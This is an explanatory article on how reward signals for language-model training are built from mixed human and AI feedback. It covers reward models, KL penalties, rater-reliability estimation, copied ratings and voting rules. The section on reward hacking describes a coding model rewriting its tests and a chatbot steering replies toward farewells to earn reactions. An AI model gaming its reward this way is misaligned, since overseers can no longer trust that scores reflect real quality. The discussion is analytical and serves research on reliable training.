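# Reliability of Reward Signals Built from Mixed Feedback Sources

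## How human and machine judgements become a reward signal

A reward signal is the number, or weighted sum of numbers, that scores an AI model's outputs and that training tries to increase. For a chess program, the number is easy to get because the rules determine who won. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for whether a contract summary is clear or a reply to a worried parent is kind. Developers of language models therefore collect judgements of sample outputs, fit a second model that predicts those judgements, and train against the predictions. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although many of the judgements now come from machines.

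The method works well enough to have become standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build its InstructGPT models. The contractors who graded the results preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not been trained this way.

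The reward is only a prediction of how an output would be judged. The judgements usually come from a mixture of sources: paid contractors, users pressing buttons, AI models acting as judges, and programs that run tests. The outputs being judged often come from several different models. How far anyone should trust the reward depends on how well these sources and outputs match the people and outputs that matter.

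### One prompt through the pipeline

Take a user who asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. A *policy* is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt, and the *logging policy* is the one whose outputs go into the record. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that the logging policy has only two possible answers. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can work against the tablets and suggests asking a pharmacist; it has probability 0.25. Answer B is shorter, tells the user that an occasional dose is fine, and has probability 0.75. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

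The logging policy produces one answer of each kind, and a feedback source picks A. In practice, judges often see more than two answers at once. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices, which are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.

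Next comes the *reward model*, a model that learns from such judgements to predict how good an output is. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

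P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.1 points more than B, the formula gives a 75% chance that a judge prefers A. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The fitting procedure starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores until those choices are as probable as possible. If 75 judges out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 75/25, which is about 1.1.

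Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice, so scores of 1.1 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 101.1 and 100. A raw reward therefore carries no information about whether an answer is good in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a similar medical comparison to show how little a single choice reveals. The judge preferred the cautious answer, but the choice does not show how much the caution counted, how much the extra length counted against it, or how the same judge would assess two longer answers. The reward model has to infer all of this from many comparisons, and its scores outside the range of those comparisons are guesses.

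Developers then train the *target policy* to produce answers that score well. They also limit how far it may move from its starting point, and *KL divergence* is the usual measure of that movement. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers the new policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

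where β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the ibuprofen policy starts at 25% for answer A and the score gap is 1.1, a β of 1 lifts A to 50%, at a cost of 0.14 nats. Halving β lifts A to 75% for 0.55 nats, and halving it again gives 96% for about 1.2 nats. A real model has far too many possible answers for anyone to list, so developers approach this solution through many small updates. The penalty is an old part of the recipe. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, already combined it with a reward model fitted to people's choices among four options.

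*Best-of-N* uses the same reward model with less computation. It leaves the policy unchanged, samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 4, selection alone raises A's share of the ibuprofen policy's outputs from 25% to 68%, the chance that at least one of the four samples is A. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N for a policy whose outputs rarely tie on score. This is 0.64 nats for 4 samples and only about 6 for 1,000.

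An *importance weight*, which lets us use old records to evaluate a new policy, is the target policy's probability of an output divided by the logging policy's. Suppose the logging policy gives A with probability 0.25 and B with 0.75, while the target policy gives A with 0.75 and B with 0.25. Then A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of one third. If the log holds 25 As and 75 Bs, and users were happy with every A and no B, the logged satisfaction rate is 25%. Counting each A three times and each B one third of a time raises the rate to 75%, which is what the target policy would achieve. This method fails for an answer that the logging policy never gave, because the log has no record of it to reweight.

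Training increases the *proxy reward*, a learned score that stands in for the *true reward*. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody observes it directly.

### Three mismatches

A reward model can fit its data very well and still fail to match the true reward. This can happen in three ways, each of which calls for a different fix.

The judges may not be the people the system will serve. Accountants hired to grade a tax-help chatbot's answers, for example, might favour a full list of exceptions, while a first-time filer wants to know which box to tick. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their own work. Their judges were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and had to infer what the customers behind the prompts intended.

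The team checked whether the reward depended on which contractors supplied the judgements. Reward models fitted to four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were in the training data. This small drop suggests that the reward models generalise to similar contractors, but everyone in the test had come through the same hiring process, so it is little evidence that they generalise to customers. Using an AI judge does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training target is then one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

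Even with the right judges, the answers they saw may not resemble those the trained policy gives. Imagine a reward model fitted to pairs of short work emails, in which the longer, more thorough email was usually better. Training against it yields three-page emails. No judge saw an email that long, so its high score is extrapolated from short emails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), makes the general point that accuracy on held-out comparisons describes the reward model on the old distribution of answers, which training then shifts. Training shifts it towards answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

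The common response is to gather judgements on outputs from the current family of models, called "on-policy" data. Repeating this over several rounds is one reason a developer's records contain outputs from several logging policies. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations, but some used outputs from later models that had already been trained against a reward.

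A log records acts, such as a click, a rating or a place in a ranking, which may not express the judgement that the designers want. People tap a heart under "Goodnight, take care!" to say goodbye, without grading the message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model fitted to a million responses from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones would receive a "Love" reaction, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimised for Love reactions, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the live reaction rate.

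They then trained on it, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the results on live users with at least a million prompts per version. The version with the heaviest weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them. It also put "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and scored 16% lower on helpfulness. This happened because users tend to give the reaction as a closing note, and messages containing "bye" in the training data had been twice as likely as the average message to get one.

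Experts and programs can also record the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first when judging the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the team really cared about. Wang and colleagues note that a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem records a success even when the answer is a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

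### Why more of the same data does not close them

Some of the error in any set of judgements is random, such as when a tired contractor clicks the wrong box, and collecting more judgements reduces its effect. If 75% of all possible judges would prefer answer A, the share who prefer it in a random sample of 100 will typically be within about 4 percentage points of 75%, and in a sample of 10,000 within about 0.4.

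The calculation assumes that the sample comes from the right judges, looking at the right answers and recording the right thing. Collecting more data doesn't fix a sample that fails on any of these. Ten thousand accountants give a very precise estimate only of what accountants like. Another ten thousand pairs of short emails add no judgements of the three-page email, and more Love reactions would only have helped Meta's reward model predict more precisely how often farewells get them.

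An experiment by Gao and colleagues separates random label noise from other sources of error. They used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and had it label pairs of answers for training smaller proxy models. The gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so the labels had no random noise, and the same model both supplied the labels and set the standard for judging the results. The gold score still rose and then fell as optimisation pushed the proxy score up.

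They also worked out the effect of noise alone. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both had bell-shaped distributions, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If the noise and the true reward varied equally, each one-point gain in the proxy would bring a half-point gain in the true reward. Noise of that kind makes a reward inefficient, but it cannot explain a fall in the true reward.

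In the same experiment, however, more comparisons from the same source led to better gold scores, presumably because a better-fitted model also extrapolates somewhat better. More data can therefore reduce the effect of a mismatch between judged and produced outputs, at least where the labels are clean. It has no comparable benefit when the comparisons come from the wrong judges or the wrong act of judgement, because the model then fits the wrong judgements more closely.

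### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model in training scores highly by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing what the designers wanted. Meta's chatbot did this when it answered gibberish with "Bye! Take care", and a coding model does it when it rewrites the tests meant to check its work.

*Overoptimisation* is optimising a proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. Both rewards rise early in a training run, but later only the proxy reward keeps rising.

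Hacking thus concerns how particular outputs earn their scores, while overoptimisation concerns how far a run has gone. Either can occur without the other. A few answers may be hacked while the average answer is still improving, and a run can pass its peak without any identifiable exploit, for example when many replies become slightly wordier.

The literature does not distinguish consistently between reward hacking and overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues list overoptimisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. They also cite Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of hacking, in which optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward, which makes the two ideas almost the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the terms more as they are used here. Hacking produces outputs that score well but that people do not prefer, while overoptimisation means that true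 preference levels off or drops as the learned reward keeps increasing. Even "hacking" alone may be too broad. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining the exploitation of a learned reward, the gaming of tests, tampering with the software environment and the neglect of unmeasured quality into a single rate. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can sometimes patch a known exploit, whereas overoptimisation calls for stopping earlier or building a better reward.

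### What developers use in 2026

Developers in 2026 draw on all the sources described so far. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can confirm the result. Human and AI preferences cover helpfulness, tone and safety, which no program can verify. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that training mostly uses relative rankings, with ratings as supplementary information, and that deployed products commonly collect a thumbs up or down. Professional workforces produce the human data for the most popular models, while many newer teams skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

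Except in a few documented cases, such as InstructGPT and Meta's Love reactions, people outside the developer can rarely tell who judged a model's training data or which models wrote the answers being judged. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is also unknown. The reasons are partly commercial, since a smaller data contract costs around $500,000 and the vendor's default terms often forbid publishing the resulting data.

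## Recording feedback sources and estimating their reliability

If a dataset records only the winner and loser of each comparison, there is no way to tell whether an odd label came from a careless rater, a rater with unusual tastes or a change in the instructions. Recording a few more facts with each judgement takes little effort at the time, and most of those facts can't be recovered later.

| Store with each judgement | What fails without it |
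|---|---|
| Who or what judged: a stable pseudonym for a person, the exact version and prompt for an AI judge | Estimating each source's error rate, spotting raters who copy one another, testing the reward on judges absent from the training data |
| The guidelines in force and the question asked | Telling a change of instructions from a change in the raters |
| The policy that wrote each output, its sampling settings and the probability it gave the output | Checking whether the judged outputs resemble the target policy's, computing importance weights |
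| The rule that selected the pair, and the order on the screen | Reconstructing the comparison distribution, detecting a habit of picking the first answer |
| The date | Finding labels that have gone stale, or raters whose habits have drifted |
| The raw response, including ties and the time taken | Telling "both good" from "both bad", and either from a rushed click |

The comparison distribution is how often judges saw each pair of outputs, regardless of which one won. An output's average win rate, or Borda score, depends on which other outputs judges compared it with. When users choose whether to give feedback, their choices add another selection effect.

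PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, records which model wrote each answer. In one PRISM example, which Liu and colleagues use in their statistical survey, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and wins the comparison. A developer would need the models' names to know that the comparison is between a weak old model and a much stronger one, and the date to know when the winning answer might stop being true.

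Other datasets don't identify their raters. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate each rater's reliability using two datasets. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so for HelpSteer2 they used each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for the rater's identity. If different people supplied the first annotation on different pairs, "rater 1" combines annotations from several people.

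### What different kinds of feedback reveal

The record should also include the form of the judgement, because giving the cautious ibuprofen answer four stars is different from preferring it to the shorter answer or rewriting it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) adopts a framework in which every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and what the choice reveals depends on the set. A comparison is a choice between two outputs, a rating is a choice of a number for one output, and a demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. The paper formalises a description as attaching a value to a feature, such as "never mentions a pharmacist", and applying to every output with that feature.

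Each form of feedback can mislead in a different way. One person may give four stars to an answer that another would give three, so ratings from different people are not interchangeable, although two ratings by the same person can still be compared. A correction implies that the edited answer is better than the original, but it is little evidence of how either compares with an answer the editor never considered. Treating a demonstration as the best of all options assumes that the demonstrator could produce the best option, but many people can recognise a clear explanation without being able to write one.

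Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback, trained reward models and policies on each in ten reinforcement-learning environments, and compared the results with training on preferences alone. They report that the varied types can support strong reward models. Because the feedback was simulated and intended to be high quality, the experiment is evidence that each type can carry the needed information, but it does not measure how well people supply each type. A developer who mixes types would therefore benefit from estimating a person's reliability separately for each.

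### Error rates without an answer key

A source's error rate can be calculated by counting its mistakes if the true labels are known, but they usually aren't. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating error rates without knowing the true labels. It alternates between guessing the labels from the sources' error rates and estimating the error rates from the guessed labels.

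Suppose three raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers and all agree on 44. Rater 1 disagrees with both others on 12 pairs, rater 2 on 14 and rater 3 on 30. For simplicity, this example assumes that each rater has a single accuracy and that the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be the better one before any ratings are seen.

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the truth. Measured against it, the raters are right 88%, 86% and 70% of the time. These figures are crude, because each rater's own vote helped to decide the majority.
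2. Turn the labels into probabilities. Where rater 1 stands alone, the observed votes have probability 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037 if rater 1 is right and 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072 if the other two are. The majority label is therefore about 66% likely, where the first step treated it as certain.
3. Recompute each rater's accuracy, counting every label by its probability. Rater 3 drops from 70% to 63%.
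4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop moving.

The raters' estimated accuracies settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. With these estimates, rater 1 is 60% likely to be right when disagreeing with the other two, so the procedure overrules the majority on 12 pairs.

The full method replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. Huang and colleagues use three labels (A wins, B wins, tie), so their table can represent a rater who says "tie" to avoid committing. The probability of the observed votes under the model never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

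This method also needs raters who label the same items. With two raters, low agreement shows that at least one of them makes mistakes, but not which one. Even with three raters who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, the same data fit equally well if every true label is reversed and the raters are right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Starting from the majority vote avoids this second solution, but in effect assumes that most raters are right more than half the time.

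If sources err independently, the right voting weight for a source with accuracy p is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and general contractors are each right 60% of the time. The pharmacist's vote then has a weight of 2.20, and each contractor's vote has a weight of 0.41. The pharmacist outweighs five opposing contractors, whose weights total 2.03, but not six, whose weights total 2.43. The pharmacist's choice is 54% likely to be right against five contractors and 44% likely against six. A simple majority vote would side with the opposing contractors if there were two or more.

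### Reliability inside the reward model

Dawid–Skene treats every pair as equally hard, which is wrong for most feedback. Even a poor rater will prefer a correct answer to gibberish. The Bradley–Terry model takes difficulty into account through the score gap, and it can also carry a reliability parameter β_k for each source k:

P(source k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k Δr)

Here Δr is A's score minus B's and σ is the logistic function. This β is separate from the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written β. With a score gap of 1.1, a source with β = 0.5 prefers A 63% of the time, one with β = 1 prefers it 75% of the time, and one with β = 2 prefers it 90% of the time. A source that chooses at random has β = 0, and its labels don't affect the scores. A source that reliably picks the worse answer has a negative β, and its labels are useful once the fit estimates β as negative.

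Doubling every β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting β to 1 for one trusted source.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that learns one reliability parameter per rater during training, using an alternating scheme much like Dawid–Skene's. In tests on MultiPref, adding these parameters to otherwise identical training raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.4% to 28.8%.

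One number per rater is still coarse, and a rater who has judged six pairs provides hardly any data to fit it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) replace that number with a scale computed from recorded features of the rater, such as age or other demographic details. The scale is a known baseline plus a weighted sum of these features, with weights learned from the data. The baseline must not be zero everywhere, or the data could not separate the scale from the reward it multiplies.

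Fitting the reward weights and the reliability weights together is difficult because the combined problem can have many local minima. With either set held fixed, however, the problem in the other set has only one. Their algorithm alternates between a step in one set and a step in the other. They prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of weights interact only weakly.

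The method produces a confidence interval for each answer's reward. A developer can use the intervals to test whether two answers really differ before treating one as better, and can make best-of-N sampling more cautious by keeping the answer with the highest lower bound. If one answer scores 2.0 ± 1.5 and another 1.6 ± 0.3, ordinary best-of-N keeps the first, while the cautious version keeps the second because its lower bound is 1.3 rather than 0.5. Liu, Lu and Sun show that the expected shortfall of this rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and they report that it can improve on ordinary best-of-N with real language-model data.

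The intervals are valid only if, as the model assumes, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, typically a language model's internal representation of the answer, and all judges share one underlying reward. If the features miss something people care about, an interval can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

### Training on estimated reliability

Huang and colleagues tested whether estimating reliability helps a trained model. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It runs Dawid–Skene on the votes, keeps the most probable label for each pair and discards pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

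Each surviving pair then gets a weight that increases with agreement among its raters, with more reliable raters counting more. With equally reliable raters and the default scaling, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, whereas ordinary training would weight both equally.

The experiments added RGPO to three methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model: direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives SimPO and IPO. They covered every combination of these methods with two models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets of 10,000 to 12,000 pairs. Each run received three scores from two benchmarks, on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

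RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four, all with the Qwen model. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant by the paper's own test. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came where the plain method did badly. Plain SimPO training on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, while SimPO with RGPO cut it to 25.6%.

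Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving pairs out. A simple vote classed 12% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, while the reliability-aware estimate classed 29% as ties and dropped them. Removing the estimation step left the DPO run no better than plain DPO on two of the three scores and barely better on the third, whereas removing the agreement weights preserved most of its gain. MultiPref's raters had also stated how confident they were, and dropping the least confident labels raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. This filter needs no reliability model, so it makes sense for a developer to try it first.

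The individual scores are less trustworthy than the overall result. RGPO's reliability score averages a rater's accuracy on the three labels, so someone who always picks the right side but never says "tie" can score at most 0.67. The average score in MultiPref was 0.65. Huang and colleagues traced the scores below 0.4 mainly to raters with very few labels, so those scores are a poor reason to dismiss a rater. The gains on HelpSteer2 are also hard to attribute to knowledge of particular people, because the "raters" there were annotation indices.

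### How far more sources can help

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask how much extra feedback sources can help in principle. In each of K rounds, M sources each vote between an output from the learner and one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but its total deviation over all rounds cannot exceed a limit ω. The sources vote independently given the pair of outputs. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best available policy, measured by the ideal judge's preferences.

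In the simplest case, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also proves that no algorithm can have worst-case regret lower than the larger of these two terms.

Over 10,000 rounds, the first term is 50 with 4 sources and 10 with 100 sources. If each source's probability is off by 5 percentage points on average, ω is 500, so going from 4 sources to 100 reduces the total from 550 to 510. The extra 96 sources are worth having only if their deviations are tiny. With 4 sources, the two terms are equal when the average deviation is half a percentage point.

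Pooling all the votes as though they were unbiased can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the regret of such a learner grows as ω√K. When ω is 10, ω√K is 1,000, while the bound for their own algorithm is 60. Their algorithm gives less weight to rounds in which the plausible reward models still disagree widely, so that a small bias cannot mislead the learner for long. Because it weights rounds rather than sources, it doesn't identify the bad rater. It also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee can fail if the developer sets that limit too low.

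When the learner must also discover how its environment responds to its actions, there is another term that does not shrink as M grows, because more opinions about the same event do not provide more observations of it.

### When raters share their mistakes

The log-odds weights, Dawid–Skene and the regret bound all assume that sources err independently. If the six contractors who outvoted the pharmacist all pasted the question into the same AI judge, which is right 60% of the time, their votes should count as one. The weight against the pharmacist then falls from 2.43 to 0.41, and the probability that the pharmacist is right rises from 44% to 86%.

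Partial copying does nearly as much damage. If the six copy the AI judge on the same random half of the pairs and judge the rest independently, a unanimous vote from them multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by only 1.6, because nearly all their unanimous votes come from the copied half. Six independent votes would multiply the odds by 11.4.

Dawid–Skene makes this worse because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If enough pairs have the six copied votes and the pharmacist's vote, the model fits best when it treats the AI judge's answers as the truth. It then rates the copyists 100% accurate and the pharmacist 58% accurate, which is how often an expert who is right 90% of the time agrees with a judge who is right 60% of the time.

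Reports from September 2026 suggest that the example is plausible. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. The documents forbid contractors to use AI for the work, and one mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had been fired for breaking the rule, and one admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

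These accounts are anonymous, and none includes a rate. One contractor said "tons" of people were caught in a group of thousands, which could be 1% or 20%. Mercor, a company that supplied two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Futurism, in an article about Mercor, reports that a company spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs. Because a company has said this, the practice is fairly well established, though its extent is not. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the original report.

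The behaviours in these accounts affect a reward in different ways. Random clicks are independent of other people's, so they dilute the data, and a reliability model can learn to ignore the person responsible. Contractors who consult the same chatbot all make mistakes in the same direction, so their bad ratings can matter even among hundreds of raters. The fourth contractor's doubt that bad ratings made much difference in so large a group is reasonable only for one person clicking at random.

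Detecting copied answers requires recording who rated each pair and having raters overlap on some pairs. Two independent raters who are each right 60% of the time should agree on 52% of pairs, so a much higher rate needs an explanation. Pairs with known answers give a sharper test, because two independent raters should both be wrong on 16% of them, while two who copy the same answers will both be wrong on 40%. Response times also help. The instructions Cox obtained list unusually fast completion as one of the signs. They tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable.

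### Using machines to grade the human labels

Reward models can check human labels, but they may share mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset from 2022, with the verdicts of eight leading reward models. None of the models agreed with the human choice for 7% of the labels, and only one to three agreed for another 19%. The researchers concluded that more than 25% of the dataset was of doubtful reliability.

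The figure is now mainly of historical interest, since both the dataset and the models are old. Even when it was new, it was a questionable measure of human error, because the eight models often disagreed with each other and had to pick the better answer even when both were bad. Reward models of that generation also commonly learned from datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, so unanimous agreement among the eight may partly reflect GPT-4's ratings.

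In a small human check, three annotators re-judged 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and explained their choices. Where all eight models and the new annotators disagreed with the original label, the label was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. In one pair from this group, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original label prefers an answer that suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggests a bed and toys.

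When the three new annotators could not agree, only 2% of the cases were plain mistakes. Nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different standards for answer quality, so a model that treats disagreement as error will misclassify almost all of these cases.

### Error or disagreement

The main objection to reliability weighting is that all the methods above assume one true preference per pair, so they cannot distinguish someone who consistently holds a minority view from someone who is consistently wrong.

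Suppose 100 raters judge a large set of pairs. On half of the pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone picks it. On the other half, a short answer is paired with an equally accurate long one, and 70 raters always prefer the short answer while 30 always prefer the long one. Nobody has made a mistake, but Dawid–Skene will infer that the short answers are correct and rate the 70 as 100% accurate and the 30 as 50% accurate. An accuracy of 50% has a log-odds weight of zero, so the 30 raters' votes count for nothing, even on the pairs where one answer is plainly better. If all the pairs were about length, the 30 would be rated 0% accurate, and each of their votes for a long answer would count as evidence for the short one.

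The same thing happens with a reliability parameter, which would turn negative for the 30. In Liu, Lu and Sun's model, a scale of zero or less marks a judge as non-expert or even adversarial. Because the scale depends on facts such as age, the model could label a whole age group this way for having its own taste.

Huang and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that the latent preference summarises conflicting votes and is not meant to impose one correct answer. That is a fair account of their intention, but their calculation still counts distance from the summary as unreliability. Their benchmarks can't show whether minority preferences are lost, because a single AI judge scores every answer and losing them would not lower the score. Shi and colleagues explicitly measure everything against one ideal judge and leave genuine differences between people to future work.

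Anonymous single votes cannot separate the two cases, but asking the same person again can. Compare the 70/30 split on length with a world in which all 100 raters share one view and each picks the short answer 70% of the time:

| On the pairs about length | One shared view, noisy votes | Fixed tastes, 70 against 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the short answer | 70% | 70% |
| Two different raters agree | 58% | 58% |
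| One rater agrees with their own earlier vote | 58% | 100% |

Only the last row differs. To collect the data for that row, a developer has to plan ahead to show some pairs to the same rater twice, weeks apart and with the order reversed, and to store an identifier that links the two votes. A few hundred repeats would be plenty to detect a gap of this size, but real gaps will usually be smaller and need more.

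Repeated comparisons separate noise from stable judgement, but a stable judgement can still be a mistake. A rater who misread the guidelines, or who always consults the same chatbot, will also be consistent. A rater's record across many pairs helps distinguish such mistakes from differences in taste. If the 30 raters do as well as everyone else on questions with a checkable answer, and disagree with them only about length, the disagreement more likely reflects taste. Written reasons, like those Yeh and colleagues collected, help with the remaining cases.

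Some votes come from raters who had no opinion before being asked, so they reflect neither an error nor a taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or make one up from whatever cues are at hand. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI systems, and that developers should check whether a response reflects a preference before working out how to combine responses. An answer that flips when the wording or order changes may not reflect one. Weighting such votes by the rater's overall reliability would not help, since the same person may judge factual answers well.

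Reliability weights therefore suit questions that a fact or a clear guideline can settle. For example, the pharmacist should outvote the contractors on whether ibuprofen interferes with blood-pressure tablets. But no fact or clear guideline settles how long the explanation should be, so the developer should keep the 70 and the 30 separate in the data, because merging them means choosing whose preference counts.

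## Choosing how to aggregate people who disagree

A developer can preserve the disagreement between the 70 raters who like short answers and the 30 who like long ones by storing their votes separately, but the chatbot still has to send one answer. Social choice theory, which dates to the eighteenth century, is the mathematical study of rules for turning many people's preferences into a single decision. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry model has adopted one of those rules, usually without meaning to.

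### The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The table shows how many of the five prefer each colour to each of the others.

| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total wins |
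|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

A majority prefers blue to red and a majority prefers blue to green, so blue is the *Condorcet winner*. But red has more total wins, because all five people prefer it to green. The Borda count ranks options by total wins or, equivalently, by average win rate, so it puts red first at 70%, followed by blue at 60% and green at 20%.

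In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when judges disagree and the data doesn't record who judged what, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their comparisons ranks the options in the same order as their Borda scores. A reward model fitted to these five people's comparisons therefore ranks red first. The theorem assumes unlimited data, judges who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any score independently of the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key identity to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

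Fitting stops when no small change to any score would make the recorded choices more probable. At that point, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their average win rates.

For the five people, the fitted scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These scores predict that red beats green 82% of the time and beats blue 58% of the time. The true figures are 100% and 40%, so both predictions are wrong, although their average of 70% is correct. No set of scores could get all three pairs right, so the fit matches each option's average win rate but ranks red above blue, even though the majority prefers blue.

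Optimisation magnifies the small gap of 0.31 between red and blue. If the model starts with equal probabilities for the three colours and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1, it ends up answering red 51% of the time and blue 38%. With a coefficient of 0.1, it answers red 95% of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the effect by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated choices from this population. After standard RLHF, the model output red almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it output blue, even though green was nobody's first choice and nobody's opinion of red or blue had changed.

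Some developers avoid Borda by accident. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. Blue then wins both of its contests and red wins one, so the reward model prefers blue. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In this example, taking the majority label changes which option the reward model prefers, even though it can look like routine data cleaning.

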